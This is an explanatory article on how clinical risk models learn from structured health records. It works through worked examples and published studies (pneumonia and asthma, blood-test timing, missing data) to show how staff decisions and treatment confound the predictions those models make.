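# What clinical AI misses when it sees only the structured record

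## How a clinical record is made and how a model learns from it

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates a patient's risk of an event such as death in hospital, a serious infection or a return to hospital within a month. Doctors, hospitals and insurers use the estimates to decide which patients to watch closely and which to offer extra help. Prediction is among the most established uses of artificial intelligence in medicine, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Many of the models learn from electronic health records, the files that hospitals and clinics keep on their patients.

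*Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era* points out that clinical records exist mainly for clinical care and billing, and their contents suit those purposes. A model that learns from them can therefore fail in a way that better statistics will not fix, because whatever explained a patient's outcome may have been obvious to everyone in the room but never recorded. Following one patient from arrival to billing shows how this happens.

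### One visit

Ruth Doyle, an invented patient, is 74 and lives alone. On a Tuesday evening her daughter drives her to an emergency department because Ruth has been short of breath since the morning.

A clerk enters the patient's name, date of birth, sex, insurer and time of arrival into fixed fields, so that the hospital can identify and bill her. Together with the codes, vital signs, test results, orders and times that other staff will add, these items form the structured record, the part of the file that a computer can use without interpreting prose. The patient's daughter tells the clerk that her mother hates hospitals and has never agreed to come to one before. That would be useful to a doctor, but the clerk has no field for it.

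A triage nurse measures Mrs Doyle's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level and enters them in the record for the next person who treats her. The nurse also notices that Mrs Doyle is gripping the armrest and looks frightened, and moves her up the queue. The nurse does not record the fear, but it leaves a faint trace in the data, because Mrs Doyle waited less time than other patients with the same measurements that night.

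The doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Because Mrs Doyle has a slight temperature, the doctor also sends blood to the laboratory to see whether bacteria grow in it. The ordering software stores the date and time of each request but little about the reasoning behind it. Orders look the same in MIMIC-IV, a large research database from a Boston hospital, described table by table in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). The doctor also considers a painful test that takes blood from an artery at the wrist, but decides against it because Mrs Doyle, now on oxygen, looks well. The structured record contains nothing about this decision. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) explains that a missing observation can mean that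 someone made it but did not write it down, that nobody needed it, or that nobody could obtain it.

The troponin result is normal. The doctor settles on heart failure, admits Mrs Doyle and writes up her history and examination. The US federal rule on hospital records (eCFR, *Condition of participation*, July 2021 text) requires the record to justify the admission and continued stay, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. Every entry needs a date, a time and authentication by the person responsible. Doctors elsewhere also write with later scrutiny in mind. A Dutch physician interviewed for *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians* said, "You do write down a lot just in case."

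On the ward, a nurse scans the barcode on Mrs Doyle's wristband and then the one on each drug, which records that she received the drug, not just that a doctor prescribed it. The laboratory reports early findings from her blood culture to the staff while the sample is still growing. Johnson and colleagues note that the culture table in MIMIC-IV contains only the final interpretation. Anyone who later uses such a table to reconstruct Wednesday morning will not see the early findings the doctor had at the time.

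By Friday afternoon Mrs Doyle is fit to leave, but her daughter has gone back to work in another city and nobody else can drive her home, so she stays until Saturday. The record shows a four-night stay. A social worker writes a note about the missing lift, which might in principle become a code, since the US diagnosis codes include a group for social needs, Z55 to Z65. For years, coders could use only what physicians had documented, although the people who routinely write down social needs are case managers, discharge planners, social workers and nurses. The American Hospital Association's *Resource on ICD-10-CM Coding for Social Determinants of Health* (2018) reports that advice issued early that year allowed coders to assign these codes from notes by any clinician involved in the patient's care. Solis (2022) adds that they can also use patients' own statements once a clinician has signed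 them off and put them in the record. Even so, someone has to ask Mrs Doyle how she will get home and write down the answer, and a coder has to find it.

After a patient leaves the hospital, trained staff who have never met her read the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes for the bill. They follow rules published by two federal agencies, CMS and NCHS; the current edition, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), took effect on 1 October. In MIMIC-IV, one hospital stay can have up to 39 coded diagnoses. Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to treat their order as an exact ranking of importance, because the billing department has few incentives to get it right. Another code sets an overall cost for the stay. A coded diagnosis is therefore a billing coder's interpretation of a doctor's notes, even though it looks more like a medical fact than anything else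 in the file.

The written notes hold more than the codes do, but they are still selective. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinical note as having to serve care, communication, billing and the law, and argues that much of a doctor's reasoning stays in the doctor's head even when the note looks complete. Researchers often get less of the record than the hospital has. Before releasing the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, its makers removed the social history section, which they judged to be mostly irrelevant to medical care and to make patients easier to identify. A model trained on those summaries has no access to anything doctors wrote in that section about a patient's life at home.

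### What people at the bedside know

Tacit context is what people at the bedside know or sense but do not enter in the fixed fields, such as the patient's mood and appearance, her life at home, or the reason for a decision. This use of "tacit" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Most of us can recognise someone's mood from their face but can only vaguely describe the signs. Polanyi argued that we rely on many small clues while attending to the whole they form, and that a clue stops working when we focus on it alone. He considered diagnosis another example, and wrote that a textbook list of symptoms is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

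Tacit context is broader than tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because it includes things people could have said but had no occasion to. Mrs Doyle's daughter could have told anyone who asked that there would be nobody to drive on Friday, and the doctor could have typed a line about the test that seemed unnecessary. The triage nurse's sense that this patient was worse than her numbers is closer to what Polanyi meant, because the nurse might struggle to say what prompted it.

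This difference affects what a hospital can do about the missing information. A new field for transport would capture the transport problem if staff filled it in, but *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* observes that busy professionals may resist structured data entry unless they see a clear benefit. A new field for "looks unwell" would record the nurse's judgment but not what the nurse saw. Polanyi accepted that painstaking study can reveal some of the hidden clues, but he thought such study always remained incomplete.

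### From past records to an alert

Suppose the hospital wants early warning when patients are about to deteriorate. Its analysts collect the records of many past stays and choose when the model will make its prediction, say six hours after arrival. Anything recorded by then can serve as a feature, or input to the model, such as age, pulse, the latest oxygen level, or whether anyone had ordered a troponin test. The analysts also choose a label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. The label might be 1 if the patient died or moved to intensive care within two days and 0 otherwise.

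Training is the search for a formula that turns features into labels. In one of the simplest models each feature gets a weight, and the program adds up

z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × pulse + b₃ × (troponin ordered: 1 or 0) + …

and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1 by the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It compares these risks with the labels of the past patients, shifts the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats until further shifts no longer help. Larger models use far more elaborate formulas and learn in much the same way. Finally the hospital picks a threshold, the risk above which the software sends an alert to a nurse or doctor. The threshold reflects how many false alarms the staff can put up with, which training alone cannot settle.

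This procedure does not separate the disease from the response to it. The weight on "troponin ordered" will be positive if patients whose doctors ordered the test did worse than others, and they probably did, because doctors order it when they are worried. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which the patient's body changes, the clinician forms a belief about it, the belief leads to an action, and the action changes the body again. The paper calls an entry "clinician-initiated" if it exists because of a clinician's decision. A non-routine test order is clinician-initiated, while the test's result is a measurement of the patient. Mrs Doyle's normal result reassured her doctor, but a model that relies on the order would still rate her as high-risk. The problem is worse when an input exists only because someone had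 already diagnosed or begun to treat the outcome the model is meant to predict, which is called label leakage.

The label also reflects staff behaviour. Whether Mrs Doyle is alive on Saturday depends a good deal on what her doctors do, whereas the illness she has does not generally depend on what they believe. Any forecast of her survival therefore assumes, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues stress, that she will receive a certain standard of care. The model learns how patients like her have fared under staff who behaved as these staff did. That may be exactly the right quantity for planning beds, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the staff, reassured by a low score, did less.

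A model that relies on which tests doctors order is fragile. If the hospital began to order troponin for everyone over 65, the order would lose most of its predictive value, even though no patient's health had changed. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, and fails when those reasons change. The usual check is external validation, which tests the model on patients from a place or period it was not trained on.

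### A thousand patients

One person can rightly call a model excellent while another rightly calls it a nuisance. In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, into three bands of risk.

| Risk band | Will deteriorate | Will not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 95 |
| Middle | 8 | 285 |
| Low | 2 | 570 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The hospital sets the threshold so that only the high band triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Here the model flags 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, so its sensitivity is 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The model flags 135 patients and 40 of them deteriorate, so the PPV is about 30%, and about seven in ten alerts are false.

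The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Pairing each of the 50 patients who will deteriorate with each of the 950 who will not gives 47,500 pairs. In 38,760 of these, the patient who will deteriorate is in the higher band. In another 7,220, both patients are in the same band, and each of those pairs counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (38,760 + 3,610) / 47,500, or 0.89, which most developers would consider a good result.

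The false alarms come from the size of the healthy group. The model wrongly flags only one healthy patient in ten, but one tenth of 950 is 95, more than twice the number of true alarms. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the share of healthy patients flagged and *p* for the share of all patients who have the outcome,

PPV = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 0.30.

If the outcome were rarer, affecting 10 patients in 1,000, and the model performed as before among patients with and without the outcome, the AUROC would stay at 0.89. The alerts would catch 8 patients and wrongly flag 99, and the PPV would drop to about 7%. Lowering the threshold would not improve the PPV. In the original 1,000 patients, alerting for the middle band as well would catch 48 of the 50 with the outcome but produce 428 alerts, about nine in ten of them false. Accuracy is also a poor guide, since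 a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 950 of those 1,000 patients, while this model is correct for 895.

All of these figures depend on the label being correct, but some of the 95 "false" alarms may be patients whom a nurse rescued in time.

### Where the record and the patient part company

Some facts never enter the record, such as the look on Mrs Doyle's face and the reason for the skipped test. A model computes its score only from the features, so two patients with identical entries get identical scores, however different they looked to the nurse. Training on more patients or using a better formula will not fix this unless some other entry happens to vary with the missing fact.

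Other facts enter the record only through someone's reaction to them. The nurse's alarm became a shorter wait, and the doctor's suspicion became a troponin order. Even a missing value can reflect how staff reacted, which statisticians call informative missingness. A model can make good use of these reactions, but its accuracy then depends on staff continuing to react as they did in the training data. It may also have little to offer the staff whose suspicions it has picked up, since they already had them.

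The remaining problem is the label. Hospitals rarely record what they care about in a form that a model can predict, so developers choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, they might use length of stay to represent how ill a patient was. By that measure, Mrs Doyle was sicker than a neighbour who had the same heart condition but whose son could drive them home. A model trained on this proxy would learn to predict her fourth night in hospital and would score well for doing so, because sensitivity, PPV and AUROC all measure agreement with the label and can't show that the label was the wrong one.

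## Pneumonia patients with asthma who seemed to be at low risk

Hospitals record deaths reliably, and death matters in itself, so a model that predicts it largely avoids the problem of proxies. The model can still mislead, because whether a patient dies also depends on treatment. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project, centred on the University of Pittsburgh, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home.

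Pneumonia led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, costing more than $3 billion. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to find as many patients as possible who could be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, with 46 features for each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. For each measurement, the database kept the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, which a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient might not yet have. About 11% of the patients died.

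The team built eight kinds of model from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of test patients whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

But every patient in the database had been in hospital. To use the models to decide whom to send home, the team had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption openly. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give better data but would be unethical, since some severely ill people would end up at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) gave the same warning about the same records in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*.

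### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches for statements of the form "if the patient has these features, predict this outcome". One rule that Ambrosino and colleagues print predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. A doctor can check a rule like that at a glance. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the program also produced a more surprising rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

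The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but at the next meeting they said the rule linking it to lower risk probably did describe the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and staff treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that followed the rule might have advised doctors to send these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

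The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums. The version in the 1997 study had about 600 weights, and the team assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways to correct this pattern, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma feature. The team was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear safe. Nobody could find such patterns by reading the network's weights, so the team used logistic regression instead, the simple weighted sum described in the previous section. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

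Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the project's datasets the network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which tested the models on 686 patients from a separate study. That comparison exaggerates how much worse readable models performed. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients, and the paper suggests that the way it selected variables may explain the drop. The rule learner, which was also readable, scored 0.85. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

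The 2005 study also shows how the assumption about home care can make a model look safe. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 patients home, whereas doctors had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had a "dire outcome", which covered death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home, so the equal counts don't show that the network could safely have sent more people home.

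### How treatment can reverse a risk

Some invented numbers show how a dangerous condition can look protective. Suppose pneumonia patients receive either ordinary ward care or early intensive care, with the following risks of death.

| Patients | Risk with ordinary care | Risk with intensive care | Share who get intensive care | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
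| With asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |

Each group's observed death rate is the average of its risks under the two kinds of care, weighted by the share of patients who get each. For patients with asthma it is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%, and for the others it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.5%. Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, and twice as likely under ordinary care. Patients with asthma still die less often because 90% of them get the better care, compared with 10% of the others.

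A model that has data on who has asthma but not on who got intensive care can learn only from the last column. In a logistic regression with asthma as its one feature, the asthma weight would be about −0.27, which lowers the predicted odds of death by 24%. Treatment confounding distorts a learned risk in this way when sicker patients received more treatment and the model does not account for it. If the hospital relied on this weight and moved all its asthmatic patients to ordinary care, their deaths would rise from 74 to 200 per 1,000.

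The sign of the model's weight on asthma depends on how often staff give asthmatic patients intensive care. If 75% of them got it instead of 90%, the two groups would die at the same rate, and at any lower share asthma would appear to raise the risk of death. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore produce models whose weights on asthma have opposite signs.

We know less about how much of the real asthma effect came from treatment than the story's popularity suggests. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatic patients usually went directly to intensive care, but in Caruana's later account the doctors said only that they probably did. Neither account includes a count of these patients. Another possible cause is how patients came to be in the database. If doctors admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but sent other mild cases home, the asthmatic patients in a database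 of admissions would have been less ill from the start.

Biology may also play a part. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 34.4% of those without asthma and 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma had died. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, the death rate with stable asthma was still about 35% lower. The researchers suggest that the immune responses behind asthma may help the body fight infection. The asthma group was small, sepsis is not the same as pneumonia, and patients with asthma may have sought help sooner. But admission to intensive care cannot explain the difference, since every patient in the study was admitted.

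### Reading and editing an additive model

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients and 46 features with a model meant to be as accurate as a neural network and still readable. In logistic regression, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. An additive model lets each feature have a curve of any shape:

z = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(breathing rate) + …

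The model converts z into a risk in the same way as before. The researchers also included ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This brought the total to 56 terms, and they could draw each one as a graph or a coloured map. The graph for age is flat at about −0.25 up to the age of 50 and climbs to about +0.35 by 85. An increase of one point on this scale multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

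The model adds its terms together, so an expert can delete one or redraw its graph without changing the others. The asthma graph has only two values, yes and no, and the model had again learned that "yes" lowers the risk. The researchers could set the asthma term to zero or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

The paper also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The AUROCs were as follows.

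| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On these two tasks, the readable model was almost as accurate. In it, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed removing or editing the two terms if further investigation confirmed this.

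### Jumps and reversals

A decade later, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured these effects in the same pneumonia records. With the other recorded features held fixed, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma, and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%, a 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk to about 9%. The estimates barely depended on the type of model, so switching to another algorithm would not remove these effects.

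The paper's main idea is that treatment leaves recognisable marks on a risk curve, which a computer can search for. One is a sudden jump in risk at a round number, such as age 80. Patients' bodies don't change abruptly at that age, but doctors may treat patients of 79 and 80 differently because people like round numbers, so a change in treatment is a likely cause of the jump. The other mark is a reversal, in which risk rises as a measurement gets worse and then falls as it gets worse still. This may happen because only the sickest patients receive a treatment that works.

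Simulations showed that both marks can come from a treatment cutoff set too high. If doctors give a helpful treatment only above the cutoff, patients just below it run an avoidable risk, and the curve drops suddenly at the cutoff. If doctors follow the cutoff only loosely, the drop blurs into a hump.

To test for a jump, the researchers replace the step in the fitted curve with a straight line and compare how well the two versions explain who died:

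T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

A large T is evidence of a real step. They test for a reversal by looking for a point where the curve stops rising and begins to fall. They ignore dips, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on either side. They also refit the model on 100 random resamples of the patients, which shows how much of a curve's shape could be due to chance.

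Lengerich and colleagues then fitted their model to three successive versions of MIMIC, the Boston hospital database of intensive-care records spanning three decades. The risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 units, but in all three versions the risk started to fall at 150. Patients above 155 appeared safer than patients at 145. In the newest version, use of water and electrolyte replacement increased at around the sodium level where the risk began to fall.

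Measured risk fell at high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and this reversal grew stronger over time. In the newest data, risk peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL and dropped sharply above that, while the use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. As treatment for the worst cases improves, a model trained on the results may become less accurate about how dangerous the disease is without treatment. By contrast, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out over the years, though the one at 80 remained.

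These marks justify investigation but do not prove that treatment is responsible. The MIMIC data come from a single hospital, and few patients have extreme values. Some people with very high creatinine may be stable on long-term dialysis, which would also lower the curve. Jumps can also have causes outside the hospital. The 2015 pneumonia model had one at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement and a change of health insurance might explain it.

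The tests would also have missed the original problem. A feature with only two values, such as asthma, has no curve, so it cannot show a jump at a suspicious place or a reversal. A reader spotted the problem with the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous.

### What the editor has to know

How well an edit corrects the model depends on how much the editor knows about what the record left out. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatic patients roughly the same score as everyone else, about 9.5%, when their risk under ordinary care is 20%. To produce the right figure, the editor would have to change the weight from −0.27 to about +0.87. The editor can't derive that weight from the features or the label, and would need records of who got which treatment, other studies or a doctor's judgment. If Huang and colleagues are right about the biology, even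 an experienced doctor might set it too high.

An expert editing the model could easily correct the chest pain term for the wrong reason, because the feature's name seems to have changed. The 2015 and 2025 papers call it a "history of chest pain", and Caruana explains it by supposing that such patients already see doctors regularly. But the 1997 description of the same database lists what appears to be the same column as "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. A symptom of the current illness needs a different explanation from a long-standing heart complaint. Perhaps the pain drove people to hospital sooner.

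Editing the asthma term alone may leave part of the problem in place. The pneumonia data also include a count of each patient's diseases, including asthma, and separate columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease. Each of these terms may reflect some of the effect of the treatment that asthmatic patients received. Caruana and colleagues caution that the graphs show correlations and would change if the model were retrained with different features. An expert can look through the pneumonia model's 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers accept that nobody can examine that many carefully, and they suggest sorting the terms by importance. This helps with common conditions but could push a rare and dangerous one far down the list.

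For some purposes, the original model can be used unedited. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that forecasts deaths to set prices and reserves. Asthmatic patients will presumably keep receiving prompt care, so the insurer should use the model that rates them as low-risk. In the invented example, the edited model would predict 200 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients when 74 will occur. A correction that makes the model safer for treatment decisions will also tend to lower its accuracy in the usual tests, because test patients received the same kind of care as training patients. A fair evaluation of the edited model would require knowing each patient's risk under a stated treatment, which can't be determined from past outcomes alone.

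A trial can check whether a model helps. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the predictions to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Their 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which access to a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

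Doctors still use a simpler tool derived from the same 14,199 records. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) describes this score, which sorts patients into five classes of risk, and reports tests of it on 38,039 other inpatients and a further 2,287 people, some of whom had stayed at home. MSD Manuals, in *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*, recommends treatment at home for patients with up to 90 points. In a footnote, it advises doctors to consider more support, such as nursing visits or a period of observation, for patients who are frail, isolated or living in unstable conditions.

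## Blood tests whose timing says more than their results

Doctors' decisions about testing affect the record, as their decisions about treatment do. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the size of this effect at two large Boston hospitals. They identified the 669,452 patients who had at least one visit or stay in the year to July 2006, about 95% of whom were still alive three years later. They then tried to predict survival from each of 272 common laboratory tests separately.

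The first analysis left out the test results. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether a patient's record contained an order helped predict survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For most of these tests, an order was associated with a higher risk of death, but for 22 it was associated with a lower risk. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

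The researchers next compared the results with their timing. For each patient, they randomly picked one test of each kind, along with the previous test of the same kind. One model received the two results and any laboratory flag marking them as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of each order and the time between the two. Both models also received the patient's age, sex and race. There were enough patients to do this for 210 kinds of test, and for 174 of them at least one of the models did better than age, sex and race alone. The timing model did better than the results model for 118 of those 174, or 68%.

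### A normal result at four in the morning

The time of a white blood cell count can predict a patient's survival better than the result does. The count often rises in infection and can fall when the bone marrow fails. Among patients with a normal count from a test ordered at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 p.m. did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0% of those with a low count and 91.4% of those with a high count surviving. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour suggests illness even when the result is normal.

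The time since the last test predicted survival even better. When a normal count came less than a day after another count, 78.9% of patients survived, compared with 97.4% when a low count came after a gap of at least a year. Across the 210 kinds of test, this interval was the best single predictor for 76, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. With only one test per patient, and so no interval to use, the result and the hour predicted survival about equally well.

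A doctor's worry only partly explains the hour of a blood test. Most people who have blood taken before dawn are already in hospital, and hospital patients are sicker than clinic patients. Accounting for this explained some but not all of the effect in Boston. Early tests can also be routine. ACP Hospitalist's *Most daily blood draws were collected during traditional sleep hours* (2023) reports that staff at one US teaching hospital took about 39% of ward blood samples between 4 and 6:59 a.m., excluding emergency and critical care and each patient's first day. On those wards, an early sample is little evidence that anyone was worried.

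The Boston models were also deliberately simple. Each used only one kind of test, while a doctor reads many results together, so the study does not show that timing would outperform a full set of results. For 127 of the 210 tests, the best model used both the test's timing and its result.

### Forecasts from a list of charges

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using only the staff's actions, with no measurements of the patient. Their data covered 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals and listed what each hospital charged for on the first calendar day, such as two troponin tests, a chest X-ray and an aspirin tablet. The data contained no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared their model's AUROC with published figures for models that had used the full records of 216,221 patients.

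| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The researchers concluded that models built on full records may get much of their accuracy from doctors' existing suspicions. They proposed the charges-only scores as a baseline, because a model that cannot beat them has not been shown to give doctors any new information.

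For deaths, the full record cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 11% to 5%, but for the other two outcomes it removes only about a fifth of the errors. The charges model also used each patient's age, insurance and type of admission, which are not clinical actions. But it had less data to work with. If a patient arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of charges, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data. The two sets of models also covered different hospitals, so small differences between the columns mean little.

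### Three kinds of missing value

A test that nobody ordered leaves an empty cell, and most formulas need a number for every feature. The value developers can safely put there depends on why the cell is empty. The usual classification of missing data, which the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1976, has three types. The clinical examples here come from *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025).

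A value is missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a machine breaks down. It is missing at random if that chance depends only on things the record contains. For example, intensive care staff score patients' consciousness more often than staff on other wards, but the record shows which ward a patient was on. A value is missing not at random if the chance of a gap still depends on something unrecorded. This may be the missing value itself, as when patients decline to rate their pain because it is too severe.

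Mrs Doyle's skipped arterial blood test was missing not at random, because her unrecorded appearance would have helped to predict the result. An analyst who has only the structured record cannot tell this kind of gap from the previous one, because the record lacks the evidence that would distinguish them.

### Filling gaps, flagging them or splitting the patients

The crudest way to handle missing test results is to drop every patient who has any missing. This leaves a sicker group, because ill people have more tests. Rusanov and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics and found that those whom anaesthetists had rated class 4 for physical health had five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated class 1, the healthiest.

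Imputation keeps these patients and estimates their missing results. The simplest estimate is the median result among everyone who had the test. Regression imputation uses the tested patients to fit a formula that predicts the result from their other features, then applies it to the untested patients. Multiple imputation adds random variation to the estimates. It produces perhaps ten completed copies of the data, trains a model on each and averages their predictions.

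All of this has to work at the bedside for a new patient whose outcome is not yet known, so the hospital needs the formula for filling gaps as well as the model. Developers often neglect this. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict bloodstream infections from central lines, the long tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. For 11 of the models, the developers had reported neither how much data was missing nor how they handled it.

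Imputation also assumes that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded features. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, works out what happens when they don't. One example is lactate, a strong blood marker of poor circulation, which intensive care staff measure when they suspect circulatory failure or sepsis. This selection does no harm if their suspicion rests only on features the model already has. But if they are responding to other signs of the illness, imputation assigns the tested patients' risk to people whom the staff saw no reason to test.

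A missingness indicator treats the absence of a value as information. The developer adds a column that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present, and puts any fixed number in the empty cell. The model then learns a separate weight for missingness. Gao and colleagues compared this method with several kinds of imputation for predicting bloodstream infection within seven days, using 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central line. The differences were small, with an AUROC of 0.782 for indicators, 0.776 for filling in the median and 0.768 for regression imputation. The researchers also trained and tested on random splits of the same two years at one hospital, so they could not measure what happens when staff change their habits, a risk they acknowledge.

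Developers can also train a separate model for each pattern of present and missing values, so no missing values have to be filled in. But ten tests that may each be missing allow 1,024 patterns. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich tried this approach in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), using ten measures of bodily stress to predict which of 707 patients would be admitted to hospital. They found 16 patterns, the largest with 243 patients and the smallest with one. The separate models did better than the alternatives on the patients used to train them, but not on patients held back from training.

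### When the test becomes routine

An invented example shows how an indicator can go wrong. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and its staff measure lactate only in the 200 who worry them. From these records, a model with a missingness indicator learns that the risk of death is 35% after a high result, 10% after a normal one and 2% with no result. Then the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone, although the next 1,000 patients are no different from the first.

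| Staff worried? | Lactate | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk before | Predicted risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 80 | 28 | 35% | 35% |
| Yes | Normal | 120 | 12 | 10% | 10% |
| No | High | 40 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| No | Normal | 760 | 12 | 2% | 10% |

Before the change, the model predicts 56 deaths, and 56 patients die. After it, the model predicts 130 deaths among the same kinds of people. Most of the error comes from the 760 patients in the last row. They now have normal results, which in the training data belonged to patients the staff had been worried about. If the hospital sends an alert for any risk above 8%, the number of alerts rises from 200 to 1,000 and the PPV falls from 20% to 5.6%.

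Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, call such a change a missingness shift. Developers can also cause one if they make sure that every patient in a study has every test and then release the model into wards where many patients lack some of them.

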